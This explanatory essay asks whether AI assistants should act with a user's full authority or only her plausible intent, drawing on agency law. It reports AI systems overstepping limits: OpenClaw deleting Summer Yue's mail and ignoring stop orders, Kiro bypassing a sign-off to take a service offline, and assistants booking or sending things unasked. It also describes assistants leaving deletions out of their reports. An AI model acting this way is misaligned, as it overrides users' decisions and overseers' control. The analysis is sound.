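# Should an AI assistant inherit its user's full authority?

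## What the assistant can do, what its user may do and what the user meant

An AI assistant is an AI system that takes actions for a person, such as sending email, buying things or changing files. It usually works through the person's own accounts, so it can do almost anything those accounts allow, even though the person wants only a small part of that on any one occasion. Whoever sets up the assistant has to decide whether it may use all of the user's authority or only the part that serves what the user plausibly wants. Lawyers have long dealt with a version of this choice for employees, brokers and others who act for someone else, and computer scientists have dealt with another for programs that run with their users' privileges.

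In February 2026 an AI assistant deleted mail from Summer Yue's personal inbox, although she had told it to make suggestions and wait. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The assistant was OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. The first thing its website offers to do is clear the user's inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

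Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that it was already archiving old mail in some of her accounts when she added another. Willison (2026) reproduces her message and describes her screenshot. She told OpenClaw to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, ending with "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw began deleting anyway. A comment in one of its commands describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that is not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and, at 6:03, "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands kept coming, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

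How much mail she lost is less clear. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of messages. Kate Crawford, a research professor, spoke of the entire inbox at a technology congress in Barcelona. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only a reported attempt to delete mail. Nearly all the evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots.

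Yue believes that her instruction disappeared during compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the software around the model condenses the earlier part and continues with the shorter version. Her routine had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was far larger and triggered compaction.

That is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. Before the incident Yue had tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from OpenClaw's configuration files, and she conceded that she might have missed one. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue later asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This counts for little against the compaction theory, because her question put the instruction back in front of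 the model, and what a model writes about its earlier conduct is new text, not a log. A bigger gap in the theory is that losing the first instruction does not explain why OpenClaw kept deleting after three plain orders to stop. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) draws a more cautious lesson from the case, that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary and that a person may step in too late once the software is running.

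### How an assistant acts

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns it into an assistant by giving it tools and running them. A tool is an operation in an outside service, such as reading an email, transferring money or deleting a file. When the model's output contains a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the details it needs, the harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another call or a reply to the user. In Yue's case, the calls were commands entered in her computer's terminal. One listed up to twenty messages from the inbox, and later ones moved mail to the trash in a loop.

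Many assistants find their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. As Yan describes it, the application that hosts the assistant connects to a tool server, requests a list of the available tools, and sends calls to the ones the model picks. The list can change during a task. No central authority checks that a tool's name and description match its effects, so even a careful user may not know what a given call will do. However, other software can inspect and block calls between the model and the outside service.

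The assistant also needs credentials that identify the user's account to the outside service: a password, a signed-in browser session, or a token that the service issues once the user has agreed. The service checks the credential, but it cannot check whether the user wanted this particular message deleted.

ChatGPT users can give the assistant access through their own accounts. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that for many services, the user signs in to an account that already has access to the information, then reviews and approves the permissions the app requests. Other apps need no individual sign-in, or rely on a connection that an administrator manages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* warns that once a user has signed the agent in to websites or switched on apps, the agent can read email and files, share those files and change account settings. The harness can give the user back some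 control. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for each connected account, and an approval card that may appear before certain actions.

The model and the harness are separate, so a company can change one without the other. At launch, OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, ran on the model GPT-6 Astra, and each had its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that by December OpenAI was sending different tasks to different models to save computing power. So the model that works on a user's mailbox can vary from task to task while the connection to the mailbox stays the same.

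### The assistants in wide use

OpenClaw was a tool for enthusiasts, but the products that followed it in the autumn of 2026 are for everyone. InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026) reports that OpenClaw inspired Meta's agent, Muse, and that OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger.

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. It browses the web, sends email, books travel and pays for things through the payment company Stripe. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up and a quarter of them used it daily. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, adds that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, and that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits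 in the first week. Internal figures from some weeks after the launch, published in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, show a little over 3 million people giving Muse at least one instruction a week, a better measure of reliance than the number who set it up.

Dots appeared later in September, at first only for subscribers paying $100 a month or more. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to its $20 plan and to users in Europe. They too can send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, says both agents can reach the user's data, including emails, logins and calendar events. The startup Instinct sells a similar assistant. Anthropic's Claude can manage an inbox, though Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, advises against letting Claude send messages without approval.

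Both of the large companies also present their agents as proactive. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". When an assistant starts work unprompted, its actions can't be checked against a request, only against what it has gathered about the user, so it is harder to tell what the user meant it to do.

### Three limits

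In agency law, the principal is the person for whom someone acts, and the agent is the one who acts. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the American law, bases the relationship on consent. The principal lets the agent act for them but keeps control over what the agent does, and the agent accepts the role on those terms. Software is not a person and cannot consent in this sense, but the roles fit well enough. Yue was the principal, and OpenClaw stood in the agent's place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same definition for AI agents in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. In their tests, the AI agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of runs.

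Yue's case involves three limits on what an assistant does. Its access is what it can technically do with its tools and credentials, and OpenClaw's access included trashing her mail. The user's permissions are what the user may do under the rules of a system, an employer or the law. Yue owned the mailbox and could have emptied it without wronging anyone. The intended authorization is what the user meant to let the assistant do when making the request, including what the user left unsaid. Yue meant to let OpenClaw read the mail and suggest deletions. Its deletions were wrong because they went beyond that authorization, even though they were within its access and her permissions.

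An agent can exceed its authority without causing harm. Zhang and colleagues open with an imagined user, Emily, who makes almost the same request as Yue. Her agent returns the suggestions, but it has also archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. She checks and finds that the deleted messages were only promotions. She has lost nothing she wanted, but the agent has made a decision that she had kept for herself.

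Any of these limits can be wider or narrower than another. An assistant's access can exceed its user's permissions. Suppose a company connects an assistant to its personnel system through a service account (one that belongs to a program rather than a person) that can open every employee's file. If an employee asks what her colleagues earn, the assistant can open their files even though she isn't allowed to see them. Access can also be narrower than permissions, and a user who may edit a document can easily have an assistant whose connection only lets it read. When ChatGPT's connections to Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox gained new abilities to write as well as read, OpenAI told administrators in *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* to review the connections' scopes (the kinds of action each one covers) and renew their approval where necessary.

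What a user may do can also differ from what the user meant. The investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table, which cost him a $200 cancellation fee. Miriam Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, retells this from *Forbes* in her opinion piece *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (2026), together with the case of another investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, whose assistant sent an innocuous email without consulting her. Both investors were allowed to do what their assistants did, but neither had asked for it. In other cases, a user asks for something she has no authority to approve. An employee might tell her assistant to approve her own expense claim, which company rules leave to her manager. The assistant should refuse even though her meaning is clear.

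A user can also ask for something the assistant lacks the access to do, such as booking a new flight when the user never connected a means of payment. This is mostly a nuisance. The danger is that the assistant will work around the obstacle in a way the user would not have accepted, for instance by using a card number from an old email.

### The two rules

Two rules differ on whether an assistant may do things that its user is allowed to do but didn't mean it to do. The full-authority rule lets the assistant do whatever the user may do, while the intent rule limits it to what the user would plausibly want it to do.

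Let A be the set of actions that the assistant's access makes possible, P the set that the user's permissions cover, and I the set inside the intended authorization. The full-authority rule allows every action in A ∩ P, that is, everything that the assistant can do and the user may do. The intent rule allows only A ∩ P ∩ I. Neither rule lets the employee learn her colleagues' salaries or approve her own expenses, since those actions lie outside P. The rules differ only on actions that the assistant can take and the user may take, but that the user did not mean the assistant to take. An assistant overreaches when it takes such an action in pursuit of the user's own task.

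Yue's inbox is a poor test of the two rules. She had forbidden the deletions, and someone who favours full authority can still say that an assistant must obey direct orders. Yeh's dinner is the better test because he had neither asked for a booking nor forbidden one.

| What the assistant does | Full-authority rule | Intent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes mail after Yue has told it to wait | Within her authority, but against a direct order | Not allowed |
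| Books a table when Yeh asked which ones were open | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Reads the user's calendar when asked to suggest an evening for dinner | Allowed | Allowed, though the user never mentioned the calendar |
| Opens colleagues' salary files for an employee who may not see them | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Deletes old newsletters when asked to "clean up" the inbox | Allowed | Depends on the user |

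As the calendar row shows, the intent rule covers more than the literal words of the request, because people leave most of what they want unsaid and expect a competent helper to fill it in. The assistant doesn't have to know the user's mind, since the word "plausibly" ties the rule to what the request and the circumstances support. Similarly, a human agent's actual authority in law depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants.

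The rules also differ in what is needed to apply them. A mail service or a company's file system already records who may do what, so checking a permission gives a yes or no. Users express their intentions in ordinary language, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is ambiguous and depends on context. In the newsletter example, the request to clean up surely covers some deleting, but how much depends on details it leaves out, such as whether this user normally deletes newsletters or files them, and whether the mail service keeps deleted messages long enough for her to recover one.

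## Choosing between the user's full authority and a narrower one

A stricter, more literal rule than either of these would let the assistant do only what the user expressly said. This would avoid the newsletter problem and require no guesses about habits or preferences, but it fails on ordinary requests.

Suppose a user tells her assistant to tidy a folder that she shares with five colleagues. She has editing rights, so the full-authority rule lets the assistant rename her colleagues' files, merge their drafts and delete whatever looks stale. The literal rule lets it do almost nothing, because "tidy" doesn't name an operation or a file. Under the intent rule, it would sort loose files into subfolders, fix inconsistent names and leave her colleagues' drafts where they are. Exact duplicates are a borderline case, so it might list them for her instead of deleting them.

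Now suppose she asks the assistant to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon, on the cheapest flight that arrives on Monday. Full authority covers buying a non-refundable fare, charging a hotel to any card she has saved, and cancelling anything on her calendar that week. The literal rule covers the flight, but not booking a hotel or entering her passport number, which she didn't mention, even though she may not be able to fly without the latter. The literal rule is also too permissive, because it allows the assistant to book the cheapest flight even if it has a nineteen-hour layover. Under the intent rule, the assistant would check her calendar, then book a cheap flight that a normal traveller would accept and a room near the conference.

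The literal rule works for a request that is already complete, such as paying a named invoice from a named account. Most requests are incomplete, so the choice for them is between the full-authority rule and the intent rule.

### The case for full authority

The best argument for full authority is that people can check what the assistant was allowed to do. Permissions are already on record, so the user, her employer and an auditor will all get the same answer about whether it was allowed to delete a file. Under the intent rule, they may have to argue about what the user meant by "tidy" after something has gone missing, when she has a motive to remember a narrower request and the company that sells the assistant has a motive to interpret it more broadly.

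Full authority also keeps the assistant from second-guessing its user. A user may have an unusual request, such as deleting ten years of photographs or flying through Frankfurt because a friend lives there, and may not want software to decide that the request is implausible.

An assistant with full authority can also improvise. If the airline cancels her flight at two in the morning, the assistant can rebook it, move the hotel dates and warn her host before she wakes up. Programmers have been the most enthusiastic about this kind of freedom. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Coding*, reports that the programmer Armin Ronacher runs the coding assistant Claude Code with its permission checks switched off, and says this greatly increases productivity. Steve Yegge, another programmer, whom Willison (2025) quotes, likes to give coding agents more and more permissions to see how far he can push them,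 though he had not yet given them access to his bank account. One of them wiped the password of a live database and locked his network.

Even enthusiasts are cautious about granting full authority. Willison planned to try Ronacher's setting, but inside a container, an isolated environment from which software can't reach much else, so the assistant would have full authority over very little. Willison later got useful work done with the checks off, but still warned readers never to do it.

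The need to improvise is a good argument against the literal rule, but the intent rule also allows improvisation. For example, a traveller whose flight is no longer available would plausibly want another one. Full authority would also let the assistant improvise in ways she would not want. The worry that the assistant will second-guess the user depends on what "plausibly want" means, which the intent rule's definition leaves open. Even so, a clear instruction is the best evidence of what somebody wants.

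The argument from checking is harder to answer, because the intent rule is harder to audit than full authority. Writing limits down in advance can narrow the gap. When Zhang and colleagues listed the forbidden actions for each test task, a human and an AI judge agreed in 97 of 100 runs on whether the agent had taken one. But someone had already done the hard part by drawing up the lists. Full authority, however, is predictable mainly for the auditor. The user knows only that the assistant will stay within a very large set of actions, and can't tell which of them it will take while she is away.

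### The claim that the assistant is the user

Some people go further and say there is no practical difference between an agent and its user. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes browsers in which an AI agent can act by itself. An agent that shares none of the user's passwords, cookies or stored data looks to a website like any other visitor. An agent that shares all of them is "basically the user", and it has to be in order to buy things through her account.

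Companies have made the same case in court. Perplexity, whose browser assistant shops on Amazon against Amazon's wishes, compared the assistant to Apple's Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout. In August 2026, an appeals court accepted that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one entering Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the ruling as deliberately narrow.

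The discussion so far concerns what outsiders can object to, such as whether Amazon must treat the assistant as it would the customer. Whether the customer can complain when the assistant buys the wrong thing is a separate question. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu wants courts to presume that a company whose agent is carrying out the user's task inherits the user's right to enter a website. But Wu considers the agent's rights narrower than the user's, because they cover only the delegated task and acts "necessary or incidental" to it. The presumption would no longer apply if the company used the session for its own purposes. One can therefore argue that an assistant inherits its user's authority when dealing with websites, and still hold it to something close to the intent rule when dealing with the user.

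The same goes for the browser makers' old idea of the "user agent", which Educated Guesswork supports. The idea is that a browser should serve the user's wishes when they conflict with the website's, for instance by blocking ads. This is a reason to care about what the user wants, but it doesn't entitle the browser to do everything she is allowed to do. Educated Guesswork also compares agents to executives' personal assistants. Such an assistant may well have the boss's passwords, but having them doesn't settle what the assistant may do with them.

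Lawyers once used a fiction in which the agent had no separate identity and counted as the principal. Dalley writes in *A Theory of Agency Law* that this fiction "has no supporters today", but keeps the sensible part of it, that a principal who chooses to work through an agent should bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice. This helps to decide who pays an outsider. But the agent still has duties to the principal, including to obey and to act only as authorized, and those duties would make no sense if the two were one.

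Many assistants get their user's full authority without anybody arguing for it. OpenClaw's documentation assumes one trusted operator, potentially with many agents, so its security boundary surrounds the user and her agents together. Alpert's *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* (2025) points out that modern desktop operating systems don't really have strong boundaries between the programs running on one machine. An assistant installed on such a system can do much of what its user can from the start, just because that was the easy way to install it.

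### Why permissions are so broad

The main argument against full authority starts with how people get their permissions. An employer rarely works out which files an employee will need to change. It is easier to give her access to the whole shared folder and rely on other restraints to limit what she does with it. She knows which drafts matter. Deleting four hundred files by hand would take her much of the afternoon, leaving her time to reconsider, and she would later have to face the people who wrote them.

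The assistant receives her credentials without these restraints. It can go through four hundred files in minutes, it may not know which of them is the only copy, and it has no job or reputation to lose. A permission that was reasonable for her can therefore be reckless to give to an assistant acting in her name.

*Van Buren*, a case that Wu discusses for other reasons, shows that a permission may not record the purposes for which it can be used. A police sergeant who was entitled to run licence-plate searches ran one in exchange for payment, which his department's policy forbade. The US Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the policy restricted the purpose of the search and not his entry to the database. Since the database could only grant or deny access, it was conscience and the fear of dismissal that had to stop officers from selling searches.

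*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. Kiro bypassed the two-person sign-off required for changes to live systems and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. Full authority doesn't excuse this, since the sign-off presumably bound the engineer as well. But the case weakens the claim that the full-authority rule is easy to check. The engineer's account could make the change, and the limit lay in a company procedure that failed to stop the agent. Anyone who audits an assistant against the permissions recorded in software will miss limits of this kind.

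### Whether better permissions would cure the problem

A defender of full authority can accept all this and argue that the problem is excessive permissions. On this view, employers and users should grant less, so that an assistant using all its authority will do little damage.

Much of the case for narrower authority is right. An assistant with no means of deleting files can't delete them, however badly it misreads a request, and many users could permanently rule out whole kinds of action. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose a similar general principle called justified delegation. Under it, an agent should be allowed to do more only where evidence shows that its authority has clear bounds, that someone will detect its failures and that it can recover safely from them. They don't consider skill alone enough, and suggest that a narrow coding agent,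 whose changes show up in tests and a version history, may be easier to verify than a stronger model clicking through somebody's account.

Limiting the assistant's authority is harder when the task needs the same permission that could do the damage. An assistant that can move files to tidy the folder can also move the draft a colleague is working on. If it can pay for a flight, it can book the wrong one. Someone could write a narrower permission that covers only these forty files, leaves out the colleagues' drafts and expires this afternoon. But that person would have to work out what the request was meant to cover, which means applying the intent rule before the assistant starts work.

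Users won't choose between full and narrower authority for every request. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, note that people overwhelmed by permission prompts often grant too much, and that the right permission varies from person to person. They imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would be too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too lax for someone who never wants to share the details.

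Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. They found three recurring aims: little work for the user, a formally precise policy, and enforcement that gives the same result every time instead of depending on another AI model. No system fully achieved all three. Of the twelve that tried to reduce the user's work, five also stressed predictable enforcement and two had formal policies, but none did both.

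The five commercial products tested in May and June 2026 tended either to ask the user for approval repeatedly or to leave decisions to an AI reviewer that the user could hardly inspect or control. These products change quickly, and better designs may well reduce these problems. Even a perfect permission system would still need information about the purpose of each request. Permissions can set the outer limit on what an assistant does, but the intent rule has to govern its actions within that limit.

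### What "would want" means

The phrase "what the user would plausibly want" can mean at least three things: what the user has in mind, what she would say if the assistant asked her, or what would serve her best.

These differ on the Lisbon trip. She has in mind the hotel where she stayed last year. If the assistant told her that a quieter one next door cost half as much, she would ask it to book that one instead. After reading her email, the assistant might conclude that she is exhausted, that the conference will waste her time and that she would be better off at home.

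The user's intentions are closest to what people ordinarily mean by authorizing something, but they cover few situations. For example, she hasn't thought about what should happen if the airline moves her flight by three hours.

Imagining the user's answer to a question helps fill such gaps, but her answer depends on how the question is worded. She might agree to the cheaper hotel if told the price, but refuse if told she would lose her loyalty points. An assistant that only imagines asking her can choose the wording that gets a yes.

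The complaint about second-guessing applies to the remaining reading, which is based on her best interests. Adults are entitled to make poor choices about their own affairs, and an assistant that cancels the trip for her own good has replaced her judgment with its own. It may tell her that her week looks too full, but it should get her approval before cancelling anything for that reason.

The best reading of an instruction starts from what the user had in mind and uses what she would probably say if asked only to fill in what she left open. Her interests can be a reason to offer advice or ask a question, but they don't give the assistant authority to override her. On this reading, a clear instruction still counts even if it is strange, which removes most of the worry about the assistant second-guessing her.

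Relatives often have to decide for patients who can no longer speak for themselves, so doctors have good reason to wonder how well anyone can predict another person's answers. Researchers have tested this by describing hypothetical illnesses to patients and asking which treatments they would want, then asking their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, to predict the answers. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than others, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

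These results carry over to assistants only loosely. Most people have never had to choose a treatment near the end of life, so surrogates have little past behaviour to go on, whereas an assistant choosing a plane seat may have years of bookings to learn from and could easily be right more than 68% of the time. But the surrogates were close to the patient and still got about a third of the answers wrong, even when they had talked with the patient beforehand. A long chat history may likewise not tell an assistant what its user wants in a situation she has never faced. The assistant can usually ask her, though, which is a big advantage over the surrogate of an unconscious patient.

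### Likely approval and harmless overreach

Even a very reliable prediction that a person would approve would not amount to authorization, because she has to say or do something that grants it. A neighbour might gladly lend her car if asked, but until she agrees, no one has her permission to take it.

An assistant that asks first lets the user attach a condition or reconsider once she sees the price. Without asking, small risks also add up. Suppose an assistant takes fifty unrequested steps in a month, and each has a 95% chance of pleasing the user. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one is unwelcome is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

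The intent rule also relies on a judgment about what the user would want, but it can withstand this objection because it uses that judgment only to decide whether a step is part of the request. An assistant asked to find an evening for dinner can look at the user's calendar, but it can't send flowers to her mother, whose birthday is listed there, even if the user would be pleased. Jason Yeh's assistant may have been right that he wanted to eat at that restaurant, but he had asked only which reservations were open. A user can approve an unrequested act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, but the assistant still lacked authority when it acted.

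Whether overreach matters when it does no harm is more disputed. Zhang and colleagues think it does. They see staying within the assigned scope as the most basic duty of anyone who acts for another, so an agent can breach it whatever the outcome. They add that overreach weakens the user's sense of control and damages the trust that delegation depends on, and that a user may have to answer at work for what her agent did. In one of their examples, an agent adds a reaction to the user's own pull request, a proposed change to shared code. Nobody is worse off, but her colleagues now see a reaction that she didn't make.

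Wang and colleagues have a category for agents that go beyond what users understood they had delegated, but they define a failure as a breakdown with negative consequences for people. Emily's deleted promotions would hardly qualify. This definition makes some sense, because good human assistants often do small things unasked and people thank them for it. An assistant that treated every such favour as a wrong would either pester its user or do too little.

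The argument from trust also has a weak point. Lost trust is itself a kind of harm, and it normally occurs only if the user finds out what the agent did. If she never does, the argument is left with the claim that the agent made a decision that was hers to make. Zhang and colleagues argue that trust is damaged but don't show it, because they measured what agents did and not how users felt about it.

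Agency law supports that claim only in part. Dalley explains that an agent who profits from information gained through the job must hand over the profit even if the principal suffered no injury. But the reason Dalley gives is that the principal carries the risks of the business and should therefore receive its gains, which does not imply that the agent wronged the principal. The *Restatement*'s earlier, second edition barred agents from using or disclosing the principal's confidential information only where doing so would injure the principal.

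A better argument for people who care only about harm is that an assistant often can't tell in advance whether a step is harmless. One of Emily's promotions might have held a voucher she was saving. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the extra step did direct harm, so there is little sign that they held back when a step would do harm. An assistant that harmlessly deletes the wrong thing may later delete something expensive to lose. Anyone judging an assistant should count harmless overreach as a fault, though a smaller one than the same overreach with a $200 cancellation fee.

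## Working out what a request authorizes

Judging whether an assistant overreached, even harmlessly, requires first deciding what the request covered. Agency law determines this by the agent's actual authority, which is what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants done.

Under section 2.02 of the third *Restatement*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct call for, along with any acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The scope of this authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal when deciding how to act.

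Applying the rule starts with what lawyers call a manifestation, meaning anything the principal says or does that reaches the agent and indicates what she wants. A wish she keeps to herself doesn't count, but silence sometimes does. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, gives the example of Rachael, who owns a service station. For years her mechanics have given regular customers 10% off major jobs. She never told them they could, but she knew and didn't object, so they have authority to offer the discount.

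The agent must then interpret the manifestation. If the agent knows that the principal uses a word in a special sense, that sense governs. For example, if a user has always written "clear out" to mean "archive", an assistant that has learned this can't treat the phrase as permission to delete. Otherwise, the agent must read the words as a reasonable person in its position would read them in context. Kleinberger lists factors from the second *Restatement*: the parties' past relations, the customs of the trade, what the agent knows about the principal's purposes, the nature of the task, and how carefully the instructions were drafted. An assistant should therefore read a hastily typed message less strictly than a contract.

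The agent must also actually believe that the principal has authorized the act. In one of the *Restatement*'s illustrations, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques from publishers, and the manager believes the job goes no further. A magazine sends a cheque with a printed condition on the back that anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the magazine. The manager endorses it, but has no authority to give up the photographer's claims. Kleinberger adds that this would be true even if the manager could reasonably have believed otherwise.

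Because the test applies when the agent acts, authority can change during a task. Kleinberger imagines two salespeople in a hotel bar. Bernice tells Joe that it's happy hour and asks him to order another round on her account. At the bar, Joe learns that happy hour is over and the drinks are now full price. He can't reasonably take her request to cover that price, so he tells her about it, and she waves him on. Her wave is a new manifestation that authorizes him to order.

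An agent doesn't regain authority by forgetting the instruction that withdrew it. When Rachael can no longer afford the discount, she tells her mechanics to stop offering it. If one of them forgets the next day and offers it anyway, that mechanic acts without authority. An agent who lets his phone run down and misses a text changing his orders also loses his old authority, because he had reason to know of the change. If Summer Yue is right that compaction removed her instruction to wait, that might explain why OpenClaw deleted her mail, but OpenClaw, like the mechanic, still had no authority to do it.

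An assistant's actual authority can differ from what the user meant. Suppose a user dislikes an airline but has never said so, and her past bookings don't show it. An assistant that books her on that airline acts within its actual authority but doesn't do what she meant. The intent rule treats the booking in much the same way. She should tell the assistant about the airline, but she has no reason to blame it.

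### Express and implied authority

Lawyers divide actual authority into two parts. Express authority covers what the principal directed the agent to do, and implied authority covers the steps that go with it. Implied authority is needed because, as the older *Restatement* observes, most principals never think of every act their request involves, let alone list them all. In Open Casebook's example, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense. A mechanic who has agreed to repair the brakes may turn a socket anticlockwise without asking, but may not open a research laboratory to develop better brakes.

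The *Restatement*'s illustrations show how far implied authority extends. In Open Casebook's retelling, Paul engages Adam to auction his hand-painted figurines. Paul says nothing about bids, but Adam may accept them because he can't run an auction otherwise. Paul then has Adam buy some first-edition gaming books, and Adam may sign a purchase agreement because that is how people buy such books.

Now suppose the seller is Paul's enemy from school and adds a clause sending all of Paul's claims over the bullying he suffered there to arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. Adam has no authority to sign this version. Signing it would still get Paul his books, but no reasonable person would think that a request to buy books included giving up a trial over bullying.

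The example of the enemy from school is invented, but the problem it illustrates is common. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, a 2018 case summarised by Open Casebook, a lawyer who advised a client on tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement for the client as part of a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it.

California's Supreme Court gave fuller reasons in a similar case. Charles Logan had appointed his nephew, Mark Harrod, to make health care decisions for him. After Logan broke his femur, Harrod signed two contracts with a nursing facility, one to admit Logan and the other to send any disputes to arbitration. The arbitration agreement was optional, with a warning at the top that Logan could be admitted and cared for without it. Logan later sued, alleging that neglect had led to a second fall and fracture, and the facility's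 owners tried to enforce the arbitration agreement.

In *Harrod v. Country Oaks Partners, LLC*, Justice Jenkins (2024) wrote for the court that Harrod had no authority to sign the second contract. A power of attorney is a document that sets out what an agent may do. The agent can take the usual steps to carry out its purpose but can't go "beyond it nor beside it", in the words of an 1864 decision. Harrod's job was to get his uncle nursing care, and he could have done all of that without the second contract.

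This suggests asking whether the assistant could have fully done what the user asked without the extra step. That test is best kept for steps that give up something of the user's or commit her to something new. For small steps that normally come with the task, custom is a better guide. A traveller can reach Lisbon without an aisle seat, but an assistant that knows she always picks one should pick one for her. Applying the test strictly to every step would lead back towards the literal rule. The *Restatement*'s word "incidental" is looser than the test, and so is the California statute discussed in *Harrod*, which also covers what is "proper and usual" for the purpose.

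The answer also depends on how broad the job is. In an earlier case, the same court let a state board agree to arbitration for public employees because the board had the power to negotiate their group medical contracts. Jenkins adds that an agent with a broader power of attorney might have bound Logan too.

A later appeal, *Maxwell v. Atria*, tested this. The opinion, published by the California Courts, concerns a woman named Trudy. Her daughter held her power of attorney for health care, and her son held a general one. The son signed an arbitration agreement when Trudy entered a senior care facility. The trial judge held that he had no authority to sign it because he couldn't make health care decisions. The appeal court reversed that ruling, according to the law firm Severson, but left open whether the agreement was enforceable on other grounds.

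A principal can always cancel implied authority by saying so. Kleinberger gives the example of a landowner in a place where sellers nearly always use a warranty deed, which guarantees that they own the land. The landowner's agent would normally have implied authority to sign one. But if the owner tells the agent to use only a quitclaim deed, which transfers whatever rights the owner has without guaranteeing any, the agent can no longer rely on local custom. In the same way, a user who tells her assistant never to choose seats overrides any authority implied by her old bookings.

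An agent may not exploit gaps in its instructions. Kleinberger quotes a comment in the *Restatement* that says an agent must interpret instructions to serve the principal's known purposes, and may not use an ambiguity to benefit itself or a third party. Without this rule, principals would have to draft every request defensively.

### Acting without authority, and approval afterwards

Under section 8.09 of the *Restatement*, an agent has a duty to act only within its actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. An agent who breaches this duty is liable to the principal for the loss. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on overnight mail and spends $150. If the extra $50 is beyond the agent's authority, the agent owes it to the principal.

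The principal may still have to pay the outsider. Kleinberger explains this by distinguishing the right to bind the principal from the power to do so. In one example, Rachael promotes Sam to run her service station but tells him to leave ordering batteries to her. He orders some anyway. Service station managers usually order such things, so Rachael is bound to the supplier through apparent authority, which arises when a principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent was authorized. Sam has still wronged her. So a valid purchase doesn't prove that the assistant had permission to make it.

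A principal can ratify an unauthorized act by approving it afterwards, which generally has the same effect as authorizing it from the start. She can ratify by saying so, or by acting in a way that only makes sense if she consents, such as using a plane ticket bought without her permission. Under the *Restatement*, she must accept the whole transaction, so she can't keep the flight and reject the baggage fee that came with it. A ratification also doesn't bind her if she was unaware of important facts.

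The last condition matters for assistants because they usually report on their own work. If an assistant tells Emily, the imagined user in Zhang and colleagues' paper, that it has tidied her inbox but doesn't mention that it deleted messages, her thanks don't ratify the deletions, because she can't approve what she doesn't know about.

Even a user who knows the relevant facts may accept an assistant's action reluctantly. Suppose Jason Yeh had kept his unwanted dinner reservation because cancelling it would cost $200. Under the *Restatement*, a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss is bound to the outsider, but the agent can't use the ratification as a defence against the principal. A company that counts every booking its users keep as a success would fail to separate the bookings they wanted from those they kept only to avoid a loss.

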